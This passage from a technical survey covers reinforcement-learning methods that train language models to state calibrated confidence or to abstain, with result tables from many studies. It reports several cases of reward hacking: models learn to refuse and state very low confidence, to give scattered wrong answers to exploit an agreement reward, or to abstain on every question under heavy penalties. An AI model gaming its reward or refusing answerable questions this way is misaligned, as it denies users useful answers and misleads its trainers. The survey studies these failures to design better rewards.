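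The ideal baseline would be the average calibration reward for that particular solution, but estimating it would mean generating many confidence statements for every attempt. Pavlenko and colleagues' method, *Blockwise Advantage Estimation*, uses a substitute that needs less computation. It compares right attempts only with other right attempts and wrong attempts only with other wrong ones. The table applies this to the mixed group from earlier.

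| Attempt | Advantage for the answer | Confidence, against the whole group | Confidence, against attempts with the same mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.9 | +0.25 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| Right, confidence 0.9 | +0.25 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| Right by a guess, confidence 0.2 | +0.25 | −0.35 | −0.42 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.7 | −0.75 | −0.20 | 0 |

The lucky guess now gets credit for its answer and blame for its confidence. The single combined reward gave both the answer and the confidence −0.10.

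The last row shows a weakness of the method. The only wrong attempt has no other wrong attempt to be compared with, so its advantage is 0, and the model isn't penalized for making an error at a confidence of 0.7. Pavlenko and colleagues note that the method needs enough right and wrong attempts in each group, and they use groups of 32. Even then, a question that the model nearly always gets right will often produce only one error, and such errors are the main evidence that the model is overconfident on that question.

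A test of the baselines used 100 mathematics problems, with 32 confidence statements generated for each fixed solution to closely estimate the ideal baseline. The baseline that compares attempts with the same mark came closest to this ideal. It also worked best in training, based on results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 68.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 |
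| Separate, attempts with the same mark | 67.9% | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Separate, whole group | 66.4% | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Separate, no baseline | 66.1% | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The three separate versions treat the answer tokens the same way and differ only in how they train the confidence, yet their accuracy differs by up to 1.8 points. Some of this may be chance, but training the confidence could also affect accuracy because the same parameters produce both the answer and the confidence. Giving the tokens separate advantages therefore does not fully isolate the two goals.

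Separate advantages did not improve accuracy over RLCR here. The larger Qwen2.5-7B also scored about the same with both methods, at 75.1% and 75.0% on MATH-500 and 9.5% and 9.4% on three years of AIME problems. Its ECE with separate advantages was lower on MATH-500 (0.03 versus 0.04 with RLCR) but higher on AIME (0.13 versus 0.09).

The clearest benefit of separation is that it closes the loophole from the previous section. When Pavlenko and colleagues put the logarithmic score into a single combined reward, training often produced a model that refused to answer and stated very low confidence. With the same score but separate advantages, accuracy on MATH-500 reached 69.7% after 512 training steps and 76.7% after 1,024, with an ECE of 0.03 both times. The answer tokens never receive the calibration reward, so they get no direct credit when the model refuses to answer and states low confidence.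 A trainer can then choose a scoring rule without working out how large the outcome reward must be to offset it.

Separating the rewards has a drawback in principle, because if the reasoning gets no calibration reward, nothing encourages the model to bring out signs that its answer may be wrong. Pavlenko and colleagues reduce this problem by including the model's written analysis of its doubts in the confidence block, so the analysis is rewarded along with the number. DCPO's confidence block contains only the number.

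### Rewards from partway through the reasoning

All the methods so far check an attempt only at the end. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, also check it at points along the way. Their method, RLCM, works as follows:

1. It cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of right answers shows how promising the reasoning was by then.
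2. A *probe*, a small network that reads the model's internal activity, estimates the chance of success at each point. It trains on the shares from the first step.
3. The extra reward is the probe's average estimate at promising points, where at least half the answers were right, minus its average at the other points.

For example, if the probe gives 0.3 at two unpromising points and 0.8 at two promising ones, the extra reward is 0.5. This extra reward has a small weight compared with the outcome reward, which is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

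This reward uses information that the basic calibration reward doesn't, because the verifier marks many additional answers. To earn it, the model has to change its internal activity so that the probe can separate good reasoning from bad more easily, and just writing a different number isn't enough. However, RLCM adds the result to the outcome reward and gives every token in the attempt the same advantage, even though it has collected evidence about where the reasoning went wrong.

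Wang and colleagues tested RLCM on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They also tested versions that scored only the final answer or replaced the margin (their term for the difference in estimates) with the Brier score. The table shows averages over three hard mathematics tests, and the confidence in every row comes from a probe.

| Extra reward | Accuracy | ECE |
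|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 47.3% | 0.13 |
| Brier, final answer only | 47.5% | 0.25 |
| Margin, final answer only | 43.7% | 0.15 |
| Brier, points along the way | 46.4% | 0.11 |
| Margin, points along the way (RLCM) | 47.1% | 0.08 |

Checking the reasoning along the way more than halved the ECE of the Brier version, and using the margin reduced it a little further. Using the margin for the final answer alone gave poor accuracy. It rewards confidence in right answers but does not penalize confidence in wrong ones.

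Part of RLCM's low calibration error comes from the probe. On the full set of five mathematics tests, the model's ECE was 0.10 with a probe before any of this training, 0.13 after GRPO and 0.09 after RLCM. So RLCM mostly prevented the rise in ECE that GRPO would have caused. RLCR had an ECE of 0.19 on these tests, but its confidence was a number the model wrote, so the comparison with RLCM does not isolate the effect of the reward.

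### Does the combined reward cost accuracy?

The studies disagree about whether adding a calibration reward reduces a model's accuracy. As noted earlier, Damani and colleagues found losses of less than a point. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* also reports losses, of up to 1.1 points on BigMath and 1.4 to 2.1 points on DeepMath-103K, depending on problem difficulty. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, RLCR averaged 61.0% on mathematics, compared with 62.1% for GRPO.

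Ma and colleagues found larger losses. They highlight AIME24, where RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO scored 40.0%. The GRPO score comes from asking the model to state its confidence, which it had not been trained to do. The table gives both versions for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, asked for confidence | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
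| AMC 2024 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME24 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME25 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |

When both models state their confidence, RLCR is ahead on three tests and behind only on the two AIME tests. Each AIME test has 30 questions, and Ma and colleagues ran them four times, so the 7-point gap on AIME24 amounts to about nine answers out of 120. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of this gap would be about 6 points. The actual standard error may be somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions, but the gap could still be largely chance. Wang and colleagues ran each AIME question 32 times, with a different model, and found gaps of only 0.6 points on AIME24 and 1.5 on AIME25.

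Chance does not explain all of Ma and colleagues' results, though. RLCR scored below the answer-only GRPO model on all five tests. It also scored below GRPO on all five mathematics tests with Qwen3-14B, all five with Llama, and all three programming tests. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, Llama's accuracy was 28.8% with RLCR and 36.3% with GRPO, a gap too large to be sampling noise. RLCR probably reduced accuracy in their setup, even if AIME24 is weak evidence of this.

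The difficulty of the questions may be one reason. As the previous section showed, the combined reward gives a model little incentive to improve on questions where it states low confidence, so the loss should be larger on harder problems. On BigMath it is, growing from 0.1 points on easy problems to 1.1 on hard ones. But on DeepMath-103K the loss is about as large on easy problems as on hard ones.

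Dividing by the standard deviation is another possible reason. Damani and colleagues, Pavlenko and colleagues, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* all leave this step out. Ma and colleagues include it in their description of GRPO and in DCPO's advantages, and they probably used it for RLCR too.

Suppose four attempts at a hard question are all wrong, two with a confidence of 0.90 and two with 0.91. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are only about +0.009 for the first pair and −0.009 for the second. With the division, they become +1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been right. RLCR applies these updates to the reasoning as well as the stated confidence, so a meaningless difference in confidence changes how the model solves problems. DCPO avoids this by applying them only to the stated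 confidence.

This would explain why separate advantages preserved accuracy for Ma and colleagues but made little difference for Pavlenko and colleagues, who leave out the division. It also fits Ma and colleagues' observation that RLCR drove stated confidence towards extreme values. Wang and colleagues' results fit less well, because RLCR lost only about a point even though their description of GRPO includes the division. Training a model with RLCR on Ma and colleagues' problems, with and without the division, would test the explanation directly.

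## Where should the estimate of risk come from?

Nobody can observe an answer's probability of success, so most of the calibration rewards so far compare the model's stated confidence with the mark its answer received. That mark is right on average but very noisy, since an answer with a 70% chance of being right gets either a 1 or a 0. Several methods replace the mark with a steadier estimate, but each estimate leaves out some of the risk.

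### One mark or the average of several

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the standard deviation is 0.46 for a single mark and 0.16 for the average of eight marks. GRPO already samples several answers to each question, so it can calculate the question's pass rate without sampling more.

A question's pass rate is the same for every attempt at it. Suppose half of a model's attempts are careful and right 95% of the time, and the other half are careless and right 20% of the time. The pass rate is 57.5%. A model that always states a confidence of 0.575 has a Brier score of 0.24 on this question (lower is better), while one that states 0.95 for careful attempts and 0.2 for careless ones gets 0.10. To learn the difference, the model needs to be trained on whether each attempt was correct.

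DCPO combines the two in its target, λ × (pass rate) + (1 − λ) × (own mark). Ma and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing the other. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B, trained with eight attempts per question.

| Target for the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |
| Pass rate only | 60.5% | 0.209 | 0.229 |
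| Own mark only | 58.7% | 0.138 | 0.122 |

Calibration depends mainly on the marks for individual answers. Training on the pass rate alone gave a lower ECE than DCPO on MATH-500, the easiest test (0.04 versus 0.05), but a much higher ECE on AIME25 (0.43 versus 0.13). A model trained this way learns to judge how hard a question looks, and that judgement may not carry over to much harder questions.

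Removing the pass rate lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, even though DCPO keeps the confidence reward away from the reasoning tokens. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to the noise in single marks, which made the size of the updates vary more. Most of the drop came from the two AMC tests, so some of it may be due to chance.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of noise, because DCPO scores the plain distance between confidence and target. As explained earlier, the best confidence to state is then 0 or 1 when the target is a single mark. A proper scoring rule would avoid that problem, but the mixed target would still understate the difference between attempts. With λ = 0.5, the average target in the example is 0.76 for careful attempts and 0.39 for careless ones, so the best confidence is too low for the careful attempts and too high for the careless ones.

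### When the outcome itself is random

Pass rates reduce noise because each attempt at a mathematics problem gets its own mark, whereas forecasts of the same event all share one result. If a model forecasts a football game 16 times, averaging 16 copies of that result removes no noise, and only results from other games can reduce it.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during NFL (American football) games. Training on the actual results failed, which they attribute to noise in the results and to updates that damaged the model's reasoning. They then excluded the reasoning from the updates and replaced each result with the share of past games won from similar situations, such as a seven-point lead with ten minutes left. If 200 past games match and the true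 chance of winning is 80%, the standard deviation of the training target falls from 0.40 for a single result to 0.03 for the share.

A past win rate reflects only the features used to define a "similar" situation. If those features leave out injuries, the win rate will be too high for a team that has just lost its best player, whereas actual results would reflect the injury on average. The trained model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model without this training, but its Brier score only equalled those of the frontier model and a simple table-based estimator. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information about the game.

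Single results can still work as training targets. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market and greatly improved its calibration. Bereket and Leskovec also got good calibration from single gene-editing results once they stopped dividing by the standard deviation. The scoring rule also matters because it determines which forecasts a surprising result affects most. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scoring rules as rewards. Two, including the logarithmic score, are especially sensitive to low forecasts, and another responds mostly to changes near 0.5.

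### Numbers the model rarely writes

Even a perfect target cannot reinforce a number that the model never writes. As noted earlier, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that models rarely state a confidence below 0.5 before reinforcement learning. It also proves that this habit slows training. On average, the push towards a particular number is

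(probability of writing it) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 in 98% of attempts and 0.3 in the other 2%. Under the Brier score, the push towards 0.3 is 0.008. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.106, about 13 times as strong. At a 2% probability, 0.3 would not appear at all in 85% of groups of eight attempts.

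The habit persisted when the paper trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard set of problems, than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each response gets a new confidence, halfway between the question's pass rate and the response's own mark. If the pass rate is 0.6, right answers get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3.
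3. The trainers draw equal numbers of responses for each confidence value. Without this step, 61% of the values would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns to reproduce the new confidence on all responses, but the reasoning and answer only on correct ones. It can then learn to doubt its errors without learning to repeat them.

The table shows averages over eight mathematics tests, with and without this stage.

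| Reinforcement learning method | AUROC without | AUROC with | ECE without | ECE with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| DCPO | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Two other methods also improved, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points across the five. The supervised stage alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.14, almost the same as RLCR alone. On general questions outside mathematics, however, the supervised stage reduced the original model's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, and adding RLCR raised it to 0.71. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to matter most for unfamiliar tasks.

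A habit of high confidence slows learning but does not always prevent it. The Llama model in the original *Rewarding Doubt* experiments started with the same habit, but it learned without a supervised stage to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

Some training methods give a model a confidence to copy, and the source of that confidence matters. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes a response, a teacher model assigns probabilities to the same tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher is often the same model with extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution.

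Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that a student model becomes overconfident when it learns from a teacher that can see the solution. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time unaided and 95% of the time when shown the solution. A confidence of 0.95 is accurate for the teacher, but the student learns to state it too, even though it will have to work without the solution.

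The CaOPD method has the student attempt each question several times and calculates its pass rate. It then replaces the confidence given in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt with this pass rate. The student still learns its reasoning from the better-informed teacher. Eight attempts were enough, but fewer gave coarse targets and left the model overconfident.

After ordinary distillation with SDFT, Qwen3-8B answered 49% of a set of science questions correctly, with an average confidence of 97%. With CaOPD, accuracy was 50% and average confidence was 38%, so the model went from overconfident to underconfident, although its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.49 to 0.27. On tool-use tasks, average confidence was within one percentage point of accuracy, but ECE was still 0.23 because the model was too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others.

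Across two models, two kinds of task and two distillation methods, CaOPD changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.7 points. Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with RLCR, and its accuracy was 4 to 9 points below GRPO's, which is further evidence that a combined reward can reduce accuracy. But RLCR's calibration was competitive with CaOPD's. On the science questions, RLCR's ECE for Qwen3-8B was 0.143, compared with 0.141 for the more accurate of the two versions of CaOPD and 0.266 for the other. For OLMo 3, RLCR's ECE was 0.229, compared with 0.241 and 0.176.

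### Agreement between attempts

Confidence can also be estimated by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how often they agree in meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this measure is well calibrated on open-ended questions for base models, which have learned only to predict the next token. An outcome reward does nothing to preserve this calibration, because eight copies of one wrong answer earn the same reward as eight different wrong answers.

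*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore supplements the outcome reward with a reward for agreement between attempts. The model being trained attempts each question eight times, and a language model judges which attempts give the same answer. An answer that matches a share s of the other attempts earns an extra s if it is right and 1 − s if it is wrong. Suppose a model is asked to name Australia's capital eight times, and the extra reward has a weight of 1.

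| Answer | Attempts | Agreement (s) | Extra reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong answer "Melbourne" gets a higher reward than the wrong answer "Sydney" because only one attempt answered "Melbourne". So training spreads out the wrong answers and concentrates the right ones, which makes agreement between attempts a better sign that an answer is right.

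The extra reward doesn't work on its own, because a model can get the maximum by giving a different wrong answer every time. When Yu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. Adding the outcome reward prevents this as long as the extra reward has a weight of at most 1, but their method raises the weight from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At 1.2, an answer that no other attempt shares gets 1 if right and 1.2 if wrong, so the reward can favour errors on very hard questions. This may be one reason why Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA, without any paragraphs to read, was 27.0%, compared with 30.8% when it was trained with the outcome reward alone.

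The table compares the two rewards on four sets of factual questions. In both cases, confidence comes from the agreement between 16 answers.

| Model | ECE, outcome reward | ECE, with agreement | AUROC, outcome reward | AUROC, with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The method also had better averages than RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, but that comparison is less fair because those two rate a single answer, while this one rates the question as a whole. Like a pass rate, its confidence is therefore the same for good and bad answers to the same question. For AUROC, a question counts as right if at least half of the 16 answers are right.

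It also takes a lot of computation. Each test question needs 16 answers and 136 judgements by a language model, 120 of which compare pairs of answers. Comparing the pairs by counting shared words instead of asking a model changed average ECE by less than 0.01 but lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06. Most of the drop in AUROC was on questions with long answers, where the same answer can be worded in different ways.

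Agreement does not reveal errors that all the attempts share, and this reward does not fix them. If all eight attempts answer Sydney when the correct answer is Canberra, each gets a reward of 0, so every advantage is zero and training leaves the mistake in place. If one attempt answers Melbourne, training favours that answer, which reduces agreement but is also wrong.

### Confidence in the reasoning

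*RL-ARC* has the model state two numbers, its confidence q in the answer and its confidence r that the reasoning is sound. It subtracts a further penalty from the combined reward:

- λ₁(q − r)² if the answer is right
- λ₂r² if the answer is wrong

The first penalty is meant to discourage high confidence in an answer the model reached through doubtful reasoning. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to an error. The verifier doesn't check the reasoning, so r depends on the same right-or-wrong mark as q.

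With both penalties, a model no longer maximizes its reward by stating its true confidence. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, a model that is right 70% of the time does best by stating a q of about 0.58 and an r of about 0.41. Smaller weights distort q less.

The method still reduced calibration error, especially on tasks unlike the training problems. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics, its average ECE on six sets of general questions was 0.16 with the method and 0.20 with RLCR. The penalty for wrong answers alone reduced ECE to 0.15, even though it does not change the best value of q, since a model can avoid the penalty by always stating an r of 0. The two numbers may be linked in practice, so that training the model to lower one also lowers the other. Understated confidence could reduce ECE here because models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. The penalty for right answers alone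 gave an ECE of 0.21 but slightly better accuracy and AUROC.

### A separate estimator

The simplest way to protect accuracy is to train the model on the outcome reward and use a separate estimator for the risk. The estimator cannot create an incentive for wrong answers, and trainers can replace it without retraining the model. They can also train it on stored, graded answers with ordinary supervised learning.

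Damani and colleagues tested this with a second 7-billion-parameter model that read each question and solution and predicted whether the answer was right. They trained one version on the logarithmic score and another on the Brier score. The table shows whichever version had the lower ECE on new tasks. The last three rows come from *RL-ARC*, which compared its method with an external estimator.

| Training data and model | Source of confidence | AUROC, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
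|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | Classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | Classifier | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | External estimator | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
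| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The separate estimators ranked answers better than RLCR did on familiar mathematics, but they lost most of that ability on new tasks, where RLCR did better in every case. A separate estimator is therefore a strong choice for a model that will keep answering the same kind of question, but a weaker one for a general assistant.

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR generalizes better. The model writes about its uncertainty before it states its confidence, its confidence has to keep adapting as its answers improve during training, and it can use the same internal representations for solving a problem and judging the solution. Their results give some support to the first reason, since the HotpotQA model's ECE on new tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26 when it skipped the written analysis, slightly worse than the classifier's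 0.24.

Ma and colleagues make a stronger case against separate estimators. They trained a small network to predict whether a GRPO-trained model's answers were right, and it had an AUROC of 0.575 and an ECE of 0.271 on mathematics. They conclude that training on the outcome reward distorts the model's internal representations too much for later correction to work. But their network used statistics about the generated tokens, not the internal representations. It also ranked answers much worse than the model's own token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.749 without extra training. This suggests that the predictor was weak more than that usable information was missing, especially since the larger classifiers in the table worked well on outputs from models trained with the same kind of reward.

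The stronger classifiers require developers to train a second large model and run it on every answer, although processing a finished answer takes much less time than generating one. RLCR needs only one model, but its written analysis makes each response longer. Damani and colleagues also tried a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the outcome-trained model's last layer. It adds almost no computation, but its AUROC was only 0.65 on mathematics and 0.55 on HotpotQA.

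## Should confident errors cost more, and should abstaining pay?

Many users want a model that answers when it is likely enough to be right and otherwise admits that it doesn't know, and they don't need it to give a probability. Trainers can reward this directly by scoring an error lower than an abstention. Alternatively, they can vary the penalty for an error with the model's confidence.

### A penalty that sets the bar for answering

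Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and an error earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. An answer with success probability p then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering therefore gives a positive average reward only if p is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 and the average reward is 4p − 3.

| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering | Better choice |
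|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | Abstain |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Answer |

With t = 0, this is the ordinary outcome reward.

In an earlier example, one attempt guessed right, one guessed wrong and two said "I don't know". GRPO penalized the abstentions as much as the wrong guess. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the advantages become +1.00 for the right guess, −1.67 for the wrong one and +0.33 for each abstention, so training now reinforces abstaining.

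GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty, though. If three attempts abstain and one answers, the answer's advantage is +1.73 if it is right and −1.73 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Such groups therefore train the model to answer whenever p is above 0.5. Without the division, a penalty of 3 gives advantages of +0.75 and −2.25, which keeps the intended ratio of 1 to 3.

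### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace confident falsehoods to two causes. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

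Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the second cause works against this. Developers compare models by accuracy, which counts an abstention as a failure and so favours guessing. If every question has an answer that scores 1, then whatever the model believes, at least one possible answer must have some chance of being correct. Giving that answer has an expected score above 0, while abstaining always scores 0. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

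They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Errors cost nothing, so guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Errors cost nothing, so guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

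Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it makes almost four times as many errors. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini guesses too, and its accuracy is slightly higher than o4-mini's. The extra guesses raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of errors by 55.9. They were right only about 9% of the time, so abstaining on those questions was reasonable.

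### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which are scoring rules stated in the question. Under a stated penalty of one point per error, for example, the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Benchmarks could still measure accuracy by stating that errors carry no penalty. Testing a model with several penalties would show whether it can adjust how often it guesses.

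The experiment tested whether a benchmark would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Each cell in the table gives the average score without this method, then with it. A penalty of 0 makes the score equal to accuracy.

| Model | Penalty 0, unstated | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
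|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

When the prompt doesn't state the rule, the method lowers every model's accuracy but cuts GPT-5's error rate from about 44% to 14%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt states the rule, the method improves every score. At a penalty of 0, however, the gain comes from the model picking the better of its two answers, since abstaining is pointless there.

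Just stating the penalty also helped. It raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the method did when the penalty was unstated. But all four models still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the method were negative, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found an even weaker response. They told 11 frontier models about penalties of 1 to 100 for wrong answers on school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 99% likely to be right. The questions may explain part of the difference between the studies, because a model may notice more easily that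 it doesn't remember an obscure fact than that it has made a reasoning mistake.

Open rubrics also differ from ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, users rarely tell a model how sure it should be before it answers.

### Training models to abstain

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the penalty has to be part of training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). They trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-4B with different penalties and tested them on hard problems from the MATH dataset.

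| Penalty (λ) | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. A penalty of 10 removed about three right answers for every error, which is still worthwhile when an error loses ten times as many points as a right answer earns. If that penalty changed only which problems the model answered, the model trained without it would have solved about 75% of the problems the penalized model declined, well below the 91% threshold for answering.

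Mohamadi and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. They report that penalties of 1, 2 and 5 reduced this to below 2%, although their other figures for a penalty of 1 (77.5% right and 19.5% abstained) imply an error rate of up to 3%. The models trained with penalties abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones.

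A single model given the penalty in its prompt was much less flexible, even after training with many penalties. Its abstention rate on MATH varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained with one fixed, average penalty did slightly better.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 0.5. They trained two models on factual questions and compared this reward with one that gave abstentions −1, the same as errors. The table shows averages over four question sets, with the models given retrieved documents to read.

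| Model | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abstaining earns −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abstaining earns 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Abstaining earns −1 | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Abstaining earns 0 | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

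When abstaining earned −1, the models almost stopped doing it. Raising the reward to 0 lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points but cut the error rate by 29 to 36 points. These changes suggest that the models would have answered about a fifth of the newly declined questions correctly.

### When models abstain too much

In the puzzle experiment, the model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every question. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300.

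A likely reason is that a heavy penalty makes abstaining the better choice before the model has learned to solve the puzzles. If the model then abstains on every attempt in a group, it learns nothing from that group. It can recover only if it still answers on some attempts. A trainer might avoid this by raising the penalty gradually as the model improves.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for right answers and −1 for errors. An abstention reward of r sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + r)/2. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG, the dataset it was trained on.

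| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0.5 for abstaining makes a model abstain too often, because the middle model has the largest gap between right and wrong answers. But that gap counts each abstention as zero. If each abstention counts as 0.5, as it did in the last model's training, that model averages 0.52 and the middle one 0.49. How much abstention is too much depends on how bad an error is.

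In another of their comparisons, R-Tuning fails under any reasonable penalty for wrong answers. This supervised method trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions that it got wrong in all 256 attempts. After this training on factual questions, Llama declined 91.3% of the problems in a school mathematics test and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before the training. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%.

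### From one threshold to all of them

When a model is trained to answer or abstain at one confidence threshold, its choice shows only whether its confidence reaches that threshold. A student and a doctor may need different thresholds. If the model states its confidence, each can apply their own. A trainer can reward stated confidence by averaging the abstention rule's reward over many thresholds.

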